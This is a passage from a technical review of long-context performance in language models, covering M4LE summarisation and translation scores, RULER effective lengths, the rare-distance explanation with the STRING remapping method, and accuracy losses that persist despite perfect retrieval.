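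| BookSum chapters | Llama 2 7B base | 11.6 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| | Llama 2 13B base | 13.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| | Llama 2 13B Chat | 13.5 | 13.6 | 14.0 | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 10.9 |

On scientific papers, the 7B base model kept 75% of its score at 8,000 words, while the 7B chat model kept 2%. This doesn't show that base models are more robust, because the 7B base model started at only 10.0 and had little room to fall. Almost any English paragraph earns several points by sharing words such as "the" and "of" with an abstract in the same order. The 13B base model fell from 20.0 to 0.3.

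A score of 0.3 is very low, since even a fluent summary of the wrong paper would score higher. The 7B chat model probably returned nothing, or something other than English prose, for most papers in the 6,000-word bucket. It could still write summaries of some other texts of that length, since it scored 8.4 on BookSum, 9.5 on WikiHow and 14.1 on patents in the same bucket. Scientific papers are full of symbols and citation markers, which take more tokens per word than ordinary prose, so the papers may have been the longest inputs in tokens. That would help explain why the model failed on them first, but it can't be confirmed from the published scores.

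On BookSum, all four Llama models score about as well at 4,000 words as at 1,000, and then decline. The reference summary grows with the input, because Kwan and colleagues join the chapter summaries as well as the chapters. A model that always writes a summary of the same length will match a smaller share of a longer reference. This may account for some of the Llama models' decline and some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop from 18.0 to 10.9.

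### Translations

These scores are BLEU, for the two tasks in which the model translates everything it receives.

| Task | Model | 1,000 words | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Commentary, Chinese to English | Llama 2 7B base | 13.3 | 7.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 8.2 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| | Llama 2 13B base | 20.3 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
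| | Llama 2 13B Chat | 8.8 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.2 | 22.2 | 18.0 | 15.9 | 13.1 |
| OpenSubtitles, English to Chinese | Llama 2 7B base | 6.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 8.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| | Llama 2 13B base | 9.2 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| | Llama 2 13B Chat | 12.8 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.6 | 21.2 | 23.1 | 21.3 | 19.6 |

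The Llama models fail at translation at lengths where they still produce summaries. At 4,000 words, the 13B base model kept 84% of its score for summarising scientific papers but only 12% of its score for translating News Commentary. Results were similar in the opposite translation directions. No Llama 2 model reached a BLEU score of 4 at 4,000 words on either translation dataset in either direction.

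Language could explain some of this gap, because the two summarisation tasks are in English, the translation tasks involve Chinese, and Llama 2 was trained mostly on English. CLTS+, a set of Chinese news summaries, provides a control. The four Llama models' scores fell much less when summarising Chinese than when translating it. At 4,000 words, they kept 34% to 70% of their 1,000-word scores on CLTS+, compared with 6% to 29% on translating News Commentary from Chinese. Chinese input does seem to make some of the models decline earlier, since Llama 2 7B Chat kept 34% on the Chinese news but 59% on the English papers.

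### Why the base and chat averages coincide

Averaged over all tasks, the base and chat models have almost the same normalised scores. The 7B pair differs by at most 0.02 up to 6,000 words, but at 8,000 words the base model scores 0.07 and the chat model 0.11. The 13B pair never differs by more than 0.02.

The models differ much more on individual tasks than in these averages. At 1,000 words, the 7B chat model scores more than twice as high as the 7B base model on scientific papers, while the 13B base model scores more than twice as high as its chat version on translating News Commentary into English. Such differences largely cancel out when the tasks are averaged. Translation also has little weight in the averages because it accounts for only 6 of the 39 sets of scores. The rest include question answering, classification and retrieval.

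In translation, the base models led the chat models on short texts but not on long ones. On News Commentary into English, the 13B base model scored 11.5 points higher than its chat version at 1,000 words but very slightly lower at 4,000.

### GPT-3.5 as a check on the test

The small models' near-zero scores are unlikely to come from a faulty test, such as one where the reference translations are misaligned with the sources or the instructions stop working on long inputs. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20.6 on English-to-Chinese subtitles at 1,000 words and 19.6 at 8,000, so a model of that time could do the task at full length. On the other three combinations of dataset and direction, its score at 8,000 words was 50% to 56% of its score at 1,000, but still far from zero.

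The steady subtitle score also suggests that the items were shorter than 8,000 English words. This version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a window of about 16,000 tokens. A text of 8,000 English words takes up around 10,700 of them, which leaves fewer than 6,000 for a translation that needs at least 10,000. The model would have had to stop about halfway, and its score would have dropped sharply.

The subtitles in the longest bucket were probably well under 8,000 words. The documentation by Kwan and colleagues lists two lengths for every item, one with the reference answer and one without, but does not specify which determines the bucket. They report an average of 2,048 words for the subtitle tasks, about half of what it would be if the items filled their buckets, which would fit a count of source and translation together. The average for News Commentary is 3,585 words, which fits a count of the source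 alone. Subtitles labelled as 4,000 words may therefore be 2,000 words of dialogue plus their translation.

### Translation with a search added

M4LE's third translation task, based on TED talks, measures something different from the other two because the model has to find the transcript with a given title among several and translate only that one. Longer inputs contain more transcripts to search, but the one to translate should stay about the same length.

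GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more of its score on this task than on either of the pure translation tasks. At 8,000 words it kept 36% of its BLEU score into Chinese and 28% into English. A low score on this task may mean that the model found the wrong talk or that it translated the right one badly, because even a perfect translation of the wrong talk scores almost nothing.

The WikiHow task has the same structure, except that the model summarises the article it finds. At 4,000 words, Llama 2 7B Chat kept 92% of its WikiHow score but only 20% of its TED score for translation into Chinese and 11% for translation into English. At that length, it could evidently find a text by its title fairly well, at least in English. But the two metrics treat mistakes differently, and ROUGE-L gives some credit even for a summary of the wrong article, so some searches may have failed despite the high WikiHow score.

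### Counting the output

The length of the output may explain much of the gap between the tasks in the Llama 2 results. This is an inference from the size of the window, and Kwan and colleagues don't test it. If the source has $S$ tokens and the output is $\rho$ times as long, the model stays within its trained range as long as

$$S\,(1+\rho) \le 4{,}096$$

A 2,000-token source and an equally long translation nearly fill the context window, while a 300-token summary leaves room for an input of about 3,800 tokens. The instructions and the solved example in the prompt reduce both limits slightly.

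If this is the reason, a model should fail at translation at a little over half the input length at which it fails at summarisation, and the results roughly fit. The 13B base model kept 84% of its score for summarising scientific papers at 4,000 words and 15% at 6,000, but for translating News Commentary into English it kept only 12% at 4,000. How Kwan and colleagues measured the length buckets makes little difference here, because even if 4,000 words covers the source and the translation together, that is at least 5,300 tokens, which exceeds Llama 2's window.

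These models could continue past the window because the scaling gave them usable positions beyond it. But they had not been trained on those positions, and a translation reaches them at a much shorter input length than a summary does.

The context window limit explains the early losses less convincingly. When translating News Commentary into English, both 7B models lost about half their score between 1,000 and 2,000 words. If that word count includes the translation, most of those items should still have fitted in the window.

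### What BLEU does to a translation that stops early

BLEU makes the difference between the tasks look larger. When an output of $c$ tokens is shorter than its reference of $r$ tokens, the standard formula multiplies the score by a length penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = e^{\,1-r/c}$$

For an output half as long as the reference, this is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. For one a quarter as long, it is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. ROUGE-L treats missing text much more mildly. Suppose a model reproduces the reference word for word and then simply stops:

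| Share of the reference produced | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 100 |
| Three quarters | 72 | 86 |
| Half | 37 | 67 |
| A quarter | 5 | 40 |
| A tenth | 0.01 | 18 |

Llama 2 7B base's score on News Commentary into English fell from 13.3 at 1,000 words to 0.9 at 4,000, about 7% of its earlier score. The length penalty alone would have produced that drop if the translations at 4,000 words had been just as good as those at 1,000 but only 27% as long as the references. The chat model's score fell from 8.2 to 0.5, and the corresponding length is 26%.

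A BLEU score near zero can therefore result from a decent translation of only the opening paragraphs or from a full-length output of nonsense. The score can't distinguish these two failures, although they have very different causes.

### Whether the test cut translations off

A limit on output length in the test software would have the same effect as a model stopping early. The M4LE paper does not mention such a limit. The published commands load the open-weight models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, its software generates at most 20 tokens unless the user or the model's settings file sets another limit.

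An output limit of 20 tokens would have reduced every translation score to zero, even at 1,000 words, so the limit must have been higher, but its value is unknown. A limit of 1,000 tokens, for example, would not affect a 300-token summary but would cut off every long translation. Translation scores would then fall with length even if the model translated every sentence equally well.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's subtitle scores rule out such a low limit for that model. They are weaker evidence about Llama 2, because Kwan and colleagues accessed GPT-3.5 Turbo through a separate interface, which may have had a different limit. Llama 2's failure on long translations is well documented, but the setup may have caused some of it.

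### Vicuna and LongChat

Some of the models in M4LE were fine-tuned for longer context windows. Vicuna 7B and 13B are Llama 2 models fine-tuned on 125,000 conversations of up to 16,000 tokens. LongChat 7B was fine-tuned on 80,000 conversations and has a 32,000-token window, while LongChat 13B was fine-tuned on 18,000 conversations and has a 16,000-token window. All four models use position interpolation.

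Their average scores still declined after 4,000 words, as these normalised figures show:

| Model | 1,000 words | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Vicuna 7B, 16K window | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| LongChat 7B, 32K window | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
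| Vicuna 13B, 16K window | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| LongChat 13B, 16K window | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| ChatGLM2 6B, 8K training | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| ChatGLM2 6B, 32K training | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Kwan and colleagues conclude that training on longer texts gives no significant advantage over NTK-aware scaling, which requires no training. This fits how steeply the scores fall, since Vicuna 13B lost 0.17 between 4,000 and 8,000 words and Llama 2 13B Chat lost only 0.07. It also fits the scores at 8,000 words, where all three 13B models are within 0.02 of each other.

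The conclusion is too strong for the 7B models. Vicuna and LongChat both score at least twice as high as Llama 2 7B Chat at 6,000 words, and LongChat still does at 8,000. Vicuna 13B also scores well above Llama 2 13B Chat at 4,000 and 6,000 words.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on longer inputs, because the models also learned from different conversations. LongChat 13B came out in June 2023, before Llama 2, so it also has a different base model. The two ChatGLM2 models are a closer match because they come from the same family. The one trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens scored 0.26 at 8,000 words, compared with 0.17 for the other, though it scored 0.01 lower on the shortest inputs. On this evidence, training on longer inputs helps but doesn't stop the decline.

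Running out of context window seems to explain only part of Llama 2's failure at translation. A longer window largely fixed the problem on News Commentary into English at 4,000 words, where Vicuna 7B, which has a longer window, kept 60% of its score, compared with 7% for the Llama 2 base model it comes from. On subtitles into Chinese, however, Vicuna 7B's score fell from 12.8 to 2.9 at 4,000 words and to zero at 6,000.

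LongChat 7B is a stricter test because its 32,000-token window easily fits a 4,000-word source and its translation. At that length, it summarised scientific papers slightly better than at 1,000 words, but it kept only 49% of its 1,000-word score on translating News Commentary into English and 10% on translating subtitles into Chinese. At 8,000 words, the longer-trained ChatGLM2 also lost more on translation, keeping 72% of its score on summarising scientific papers and 4% on translating the same subtitles.

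These losses could come from an output limit in the test software or from the training data, but not from a lack of room in the context window. People rarely ask a chatbot to translate thousands of words in one go, so the conversations used in training may have included many long inputs but very few long outputs.

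## Base models on the RULER test

A model can accept far more text than it uses well, as LongChat 7B did with long translations. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to measure this difference. Its software generates the inputs, so the same task can run at any length from about 4,000 tokens (4k) to 128,000 (128k). This avoids the change of documents between lengths that complicates M4LE's results.

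### Thirteen tasks and one threshold

RULER has 13 tasks of four kinds:

- Eight tasks test retrieval. In the easiest, the model has to find a seven-digit number among a few endlessly repeated sentences. In the hardest, the input consists entirely of pairs of random 32-digit codes, and the model has to give the partner of one of them.
- One task tests variable tracking. Statements such as "X2 = X1" lie scattered through filler text, and the model has to name all five variables that share a value.
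- Two tasks test aggregation. In one, the model gets a long list of words and has to return the ten that occur 30 times each, while all the others occur three times. In the other, it has to return the three most frequent words of a coded text.
- Two tasks use real questions from existing datasets. The paragraph with the answer sits among unrelated paragraphs.

Each task has 500 inputs per length, and the score is the share of the expected items that appear in the output. Every prompt ends with the opening words of the answer, which makes a base model less likely to continue with unrelated text.

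A model's effective length is the longest input at which its average score over the 13 tasks exceeds a fixed threshold. For base models the threshold is 79.4%, the Llama 2 7B base model's score at 4k, its full context window. For instruction-tuned models it is 85.6%, the score of the chat version. These thresholds are conventions and don't mark any particular change in how a model behaves.

### Losses inside the window and beyond it

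The base models that Hsieh and colleagues tested date from 2023 and early 2024. Scores in italics are for inputs longer than the context window the developers claimed.

| Base model | Claimed window | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4k | 79.4 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32k | 91.8 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 85.8 | *66.9* | *29.0* | 32k |
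| Mistral 7B | 32k | 91.6 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 77.2 | *52.3* | *8.0* | 16k |
| LongLoRA 7B | 100k | 81.9 | 80.4 | 75.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | *0.0* | 8k |
| Together 7B | 32k | 84.6 | 78.7 | 68.3 | 57.9 | *0.0* | *0.0* | 4k |
| Jamba 52B | 256k | 81.2 | 75.4 | 68.8 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 51.4 | 4k |
| LWM 7B | 1M | 77.5 | 74.0 | 69.6 | 64.6 | 61.3 | 59.0 | under 4k |
| YaRN 7B | 128k | 77.3 | 67.5 | 59.0 | 47.3 | 38.6 | 13.9 | under 4k |

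Mistral 7B lost 14 points inside its 32k window and another 69 beyond it. It scored 77.2 at 32k, just under the threshold, so its effective length is 16k, half of what its developers claimed. Mixtral, a larger model from the same company, lost only 6 points inside the same window. It also declined beyond 32k, but at positions absent from its training, as LLaMA did past 2,048 tokens. Together and LongLoRA's scores of exactly zero were also at such positions.

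The YaRN model is Llama 2 7B, rescaled and trained further to reach 128k. All of its losses occur within that claimed window. At 4k, its average score was two points lower than the original model's, but scores on some tasks changed more, with question answering falling from 48.6 to 29.7 and variable tracking rising from 58.8 to 84.6.

The YaRN model's average score fell ten points between 4k and 8k, and variable tracking and the two aggregation tasks accounted for two thirds of that loss. Variable tracking dropped from 84.6 to 43.6 and aggregation from 70.6 to 49.2, while the average for the eight retrieval tasks fell only from 89.9 to 86.1. At 64k the model's overall average was 38.6, but it still scored 99.2 on the easiest retrieval task, finding a hidden number, so a developer who tested only that task would have concluded that the model handled 64k almost perfectly.

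A weakness of the threshold is that effective length depends on both how well a model does on short inputs and how fast it declines, while a user with long documents may care mostly about the decline. LWM kept 76% of its 4k score at 128k, the smallest loss in the table, but it has no effective length because it started below the threshold of 79.4. Jamba's effective length is a quarter of Mistral 7B's, although Jamba scored 51.4 at 128k and Mistral scored 8.0.

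Hsieh and colleagues also compared LWM models of the same size with different training windows. Scores fell in a nearly straight line with each doubling of the input within the training window, then dropped abruptly just past it.

### Long distances are rare in training

Unseen positions cannot explain a loss at 8k in a model trained for 128k. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, propose that such models have seen the long distances, but too seldom. With RoPE, the relevant count is how many pairs of tokens lie at each distance. A text of $L$ tokens contains

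$$f(d) = L - d$$

pairs at distance $d$. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 4,095 pairs are at distance 1, 2,096 are at distance 2,000, and only 96 are at distance 4,000. A text of 4,000 tokens or fewer has no pair at distance 4,000. If the training data were one text of 4,096 tokens and ten of 1,000, pairs at distance 1 would outnumber pairs at distance 4,000 by 147 to 1.

An and colleagues counted distances in SlimPajama, a public training corpus of 627 billion tokens, cut into texts of at most 2,048 tokens. Distances up to 1,024 made up more than 80% of the total, and distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5%. Even if every text had been 2,048 tokens long, distances of 1,536 or more would have made up only about 6%, so at this length most of the imbalance comes from the subtraction in the formula.

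Short documents matter more when the window is larger. *SkyLadder* (2025), a study of window sizes in pretraining, examined models with a maximum length of 8k that attend only within a document. Fewer than 1% of the stretches of text available to these models reached that maximum. However, the study's 1-billion-parameter models generally scored higher on standard benchmarks when they trained with shorter windows.

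With RoPE, the same weights produce the queries and keys at every distance, whether 10 tokens or 4,000. The millions of short-distance pairs in the training data largely determine those weights, and weights that work badly at 4,000 tokens add little to the training loss. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in their survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe this as gradient decay at rare positions, but they restate the explanation without adding a new test of it.

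### A probe with two small models

Developers seldom publish the lengths of their training texts, so An and colleagues trained two models themselves. Both had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens of SlimPajama, one with a context window of 2,048 tokens and the other with 4,096. After every 10 billion tokens of training, the researchers hid four six-digit numbers in a collection of essays and asked the model for all four. They lengthened the input by 128 tokens at a time until the model could no longer find at least two. This measure of effective length uses a different rule from RULER's and is based only on retrieval.

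Both models reached an effective length of 1,024 after about 300 billion tokens. The model with the larger window reached about 1,400 after 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. The distance counts also begin to diverge at 1,024. The two windows supply similar numbers of pairs up to that distance, and the larger window supplies more and more beyond it.

The two models' results match when compared by the number of token pairs seen at a given distance instead of by training tokens. Each model had been trained on about 100 billion pairs of tokens 1,280 positions apart by the time its effective length reached 1,280. Window size made no visible difference except through its effect on this count.

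Two training runs can't establish that the count is the cause. An and colleagues could not change it directly, only through the window size and the amount of training, and a text with more long distances also gives a model more practice at using distant content. Other results suggest that frequency is only part of the explanation:

- Hsieh and colleagues compared Yi models with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters that had trained on the same mix of data up to the same length. The 34B model declined clearly less than the 6B model, although both had the same opportunity to learn long distances.
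- In An and colleagues' own tests, Llama 2 7B found the four numbers 98% of the time at its full window of 4,096 tokens. TinyLlama 1.1B, trained on three trillion tokens, managed 70% at 2,048.

### Replacing rare distances with familiar ones

If the model has the ability but lacks practice with certain distances, one could disguise long distances as shorter ones. An and colleagues do this at inference, without training, in a method called STRING. For a window of $L$ tokens, they choose a shift $S$ of about a third of $L$ and a small number $W$, usually 128. The model then uses the distance

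$$d' = \begin{cases} d & \text{if } d < S \\ d - S + W & \text{if } d \ge S \end{cases}$$

In Llama 3.1, which has a window of 131,072 tokens, $S$ is about 43,700. A token 1,000 positions back keeps its true distance, while one 100,000 positions back gets a distance of about 56,400. No distance exceeds about 87,500, so the final third of the range, which is the rarest in training, is unused.

The drawback is that some tokens share a distance. The model treats a token 1,000 positions back and one about 44,600 back as equally far away, and can distinguish them only by their content. Adding $W$ ensures that none of the nearest 128 tokens shares its distance with another token, since the model needs their exact order to write fluent text.

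The lower part of the table covers InfiniteBench, a benchmark of tasks with very long inputs. In its key-value task, a model must find the value paired with one code in a long list of pairs.

| Test | Model | Original positions | STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden numbers, full window | Llama 2 7B base | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| | Mistral 7B base | 52.8 | 73.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B base | 66.0 | 95.2 |
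| RULER, 128k | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| | Qwen2 72B | 53.7 | 84.6 |
| InfiniteBench, key-value retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0 | 83.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.2 | 76.1 |
| InfiniteBench, English summaries | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.0 | 28.2 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.9 | 27.6 |

Retrieval improved greatly while the weights stayed the same, so the original positions must have been limiting these models' accuracy. The location of the errors is also consistent with this explanation. In every open-weight model that An and colleagues examined, failures were most common when the number was in the first third of the document, farthest from the question at the end.

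However, the biggest gain on RULER is weak evidence for the explanation. According to Hsieh and colleagues, Qwen2 trained on texts of up to 32k and reaches 128k by extrapolation. Most of the distances that STRING removed were ones Qwen2 had never seen, so its 31-point gain comes largely from repairing unseen positions. Llama 3.1 is a fairer test because it trained at 128k, and the 8B version gained only 3 points. Four other methods, adapted to avoid the top third of the range, slightly lowered that model's score. Avoiding rare distances is evidently not enough, and how a method replaces them also matters.

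STRING also helped much less outside retrieval. Key-value retrieval accounts for about three quarters of the 8B model's gain on InfiniteBench. The model's summarisation score rose by two points, and its score for answering questions about long texts rose by 0.2. The summarisation gain may be small partly because the metric is a form of ROUGE. On RULER, the model's variable tracking score rose from 70.4 to 88.1, but its aggregation score rose only from 36.2 to 37.6.

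Another limit An and colleagues name is that their probe covers windows of at most 4,096 tokens, while Llama 3.1 went through six stages of long-text training with an undisclosed mix of lengths. Nobody outside Meta can count how often that training included a distance of 100,000 tokens.

Training at long distances still has an advantage over remapping. *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) examines the indexer, a small component that selects which tokens a model's attention reads. An indexer trained on 8k sequences raised perplexity by 1,098% on 32k inputs. Remapping its positions at inference cut that increase to 1.7% and let the model find all eight hidden passcodes instead of none. An indexer trained at 32k still did better by about half a percentage point and selected tokens more accurately.

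### Newer open-weight models

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of fully open models, gives RULER scores for several recent base models. The second column is based on the threshold of 79.4.

| Base model | Longest above 79.4 | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 8k | 85.5 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 62.4 | – | – |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 16k | 85.9 | 81.3 | 76.1 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 54.8 |
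| Apertus 1.5 70B | 16k | 86.8 | 85.5 | 78.8 | 71.9 | 61.8 | 51.0 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 32k | 92.7 | 89.4 | 83.9 | 76.3 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64k | 91.3 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 85.1 | 78.8 | – |

Dashes mark lengths the model cannot accept. None of the five models stays above the threshold over its whole context window, though Gemma 3 comes within a point. Every model's score declines gradually, with no collapse between 8k and 16k tokens.

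The threshold is only a rough guide here, because test set-ups differ. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports an average of 80.2 for OLMo 3 7B at lengths up to 64k, whereas the average of the model's four scores above is 74. A gap of that size could change a model's effective length by one step or more.

The results of Apertus's later training only partly fit the rare-distance explanation. Instruction tuning on short texts made its retrieval on long inputs collapse, and a further stage with long texts restored it, as the explanation predicts. But reinforcement learning and preference training then raised its RULER scores further, although neither used long documents.

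Instruction-tuned models now score much higher at 128k tokens than those of 2024 did. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists a score of 96.8 for Nemotron 3 Super, taken from NVIDIA's own model card. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls the benchmark largely saturated for frontier models. A revised version is less saturated. NVIDIA's *long context* documentation shows Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 falling from 87.3 at 8k to 78.2 at 128k on that version, and further as inputs approach a million tokens.

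### From retrieval to summaries and translations

A low retrieval score is more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot find a number in the opening pages is unlikely to summarise or translate those pages faithfully. But answer formatting can also lower scores. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three models on a small version of RULER, at lengths from 4k to 32k tokens. All three did better with only the three most relevant passages than with the full text, but part of the difference came from answers in a format that the scoring program could not read.

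Retrieval tests can also give very different impressions of the same model. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) reports that as inputs grew from 8k to 128k tokens, one model's recall fell from 96.6 to 46.9 on RULER and from 95.9 to 14.0 on HELMET. The two suites use different tasks and averages, so their scores are not directly comparable.

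Hsieh and colleagues designed the aggregation tasks as a stand-in for summarisation, but say they could not verify the connection. Results for LongChat 7B, which was tested on both RULER and M4LE, give it little support. The model's aggregation score fell from 74.3 at 4k to 50.7 at 8k, yet it summarised scientific papers of 4,000 words (about 5,300 tokens) slightly better than papers of 1,000. Its retrieval score was also a poor guide to translation. Retrieval was 92.2 at 8k, almost the same as at 4k, but the model kept only a tenth of its translation score on subtitles of 4,000 words.

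Translation and summarisation also require the model to use information at different distances. Suppose a source has 2,000 tokens and its translation is equally long. When the model writes the 500th or the 1,500th token of the translation, the matching source token is 2,000 positions back. If the source and translation together fit in the window, this distance is never more than half the window. To summarise the opening of a text that nearly fills the window, the model has to reach back almost the window's full length. Distances that are rare in training should therefore reduce accuracy more in summaries of very long texts than in translations that fit in the window, unless most of the training texts were short. An and colleagues did not test this, and STRING's small gains on summaries suggest that distance is not the main obstacle in summarisation either.

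RULER tasks require answers of at most ten words or a few numbers, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model handles thousands of tokens of its own output. A model translating a document also has to find the right place in the source again for every sentence. If each lookup succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the model would still miss at least one sentence in 63% of 100-sentence documents.

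## Losses that remain when the model finds the right passage

Most tasks require the model to use a passage as well as find it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long input still lowers accuracy when the model can find everything it needs. They took short problems that models usually solve, added irrelevant text, and checked separately whether the model could still copy out the original problem.

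### Short problems in long inputs

They used three existing test sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and HumanEval (short Python programs). They also wrote a task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them. They split every problem into evidence, such as the list of values, and a question, such as the request for a sum. They put the evidence in one piece at the start of the input, where models tend to find it most easily, and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of essays by the investor Paul Graham in between.

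To check retrieval, they gave the model the same long input and asked it to recite the evidence and the question word for word. Any deviation counted as a failure. They tested two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has a 128,000-token window, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, which has a 32,000-token window. The figures are percentages of problems.

| Model | Task | Solved, no essays | Solved, 7,500 tokens | Solved, 30,000 | Recited, 7,500 | Recited, 30,000 |
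|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Variable sums | 96.0 | 37.0 | 11.0 | 92.0 | 83.0 |
| | GSM8K | 87.8 | 82.4 | 75.5 | 92.2 | 89.0 |
| | MMLU | 63.2 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| | HumanEval | 57.3 | 37.2 | 9.7 | 99.0 | 89.2 |
| Mistral | Variable sums | 68.0 | 24.0 | 2.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| | GSM8K | 70.6 | 43.4 | 36.4 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| | MMLU | 54.1 | 40.2 | 33.8 | 97.7 | 68.5 |
| | HumanEval | 34.8 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 91.0 |

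Mistral recited only 68.5% of the MMLU problems at 30,000 tokens, but failures to recite the problem can't explain most of the losses. At that length, Llama recited 83% of the variable problems and solved 11%, so it copied at least 72% of them without a mistake but failed to solve them. Much of the loss in accuracy had occurred by 7,500 tokens.

The recital check is still weaker than it looks, because the model recited the evidence and solved the problem in separate runs. Copying is an easy kind of lookup, since each copied word helps the model locate the next, whereas adding three variables requires finding three separate lines of a list. A perfect recital shows that the model could retrieve the evidence, but it may still have used the wrong lines when it solved the problem.

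### Spaces and masks instead of essays

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with fillers that should distract less. In one test they put blank spaces between the evidence and the question. In another they put the spaces before the evidence, which kept the evidence and question together at the end. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, though it still took up position numbers. The table gives the percentage points lost at 30,000 tokens of filler.

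| Model | Task | Essays | Spaces between | Spaces before | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Variable sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| | GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| | MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| | HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral | Variable sums | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| | GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| | MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
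| | HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Each experiment was run once, and Mistral's GSM8K score without any filler varied between 64% and 71% from one experiment to another, so differences of a few points mean little. On the variable sums, the gap between essay filler and spaces is far too large to be noise, so the content of the filler matters. Every model still lost accuracy on every task with every filler.

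Du and colleagues tested the three closed models only with spaces between evidence and question, and these models mostly lost less accuracy than the open ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved all the variable sums at every length. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and at most 3 on the other two tasks, while Gemini gained 6 points on GSM8K and lost at most 4 on the others.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are harder to interpret. Its MMLU score fell from 82% to 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it refused to answer or answered in an unexpected format. The results table also lists it as Claude 3.5 and gives identical figures for two of its four tasks, so one row was probably copied by mistake. Du and colleagues did not check whether the closed models could recite the text, because these models sometimes refused to do so.

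### Attention dilution in numbers

One candidate explanation is attention dilution, the softmax effect that lowers a useful token's weight as the input grows. Suppose that token scores 8 points higher than every other one. Its weight among $n$ tokens is

$$w(n) = \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + (n-1)}$$

where $e^8$ is about 2,981:

| Tokens | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
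| Weight on the useful token | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The weight declines smoothly, with no sudden drop at 4,000 or 8,000. Under this formula, no doubling of the input can lower the weight by more than 0.17, whatever the score advantage. Dilution therefore predicts a gradual decline, unlike the collapse of Llama 3 8B, which lost nearly its whole RULER score in a single doubling just past its window.

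Accuracy doesn't necessarily fall linearly with the weight, though. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured how much attention a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" received when hidden in filler. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost almost no accuracy until the attention on that sentence fell to about 0.35, after which its losses rose steeply. In the idealised calculation, with a score advantage of 8, the weight falls to 0.35 at about 5,500 tokens, which is consistent with a failure between 4,000 and 8,000. With an advantage of 10, it reaches 0.35 at about 41,000 tokens, so the calculation can't predict where a given model fails without that model's scores.

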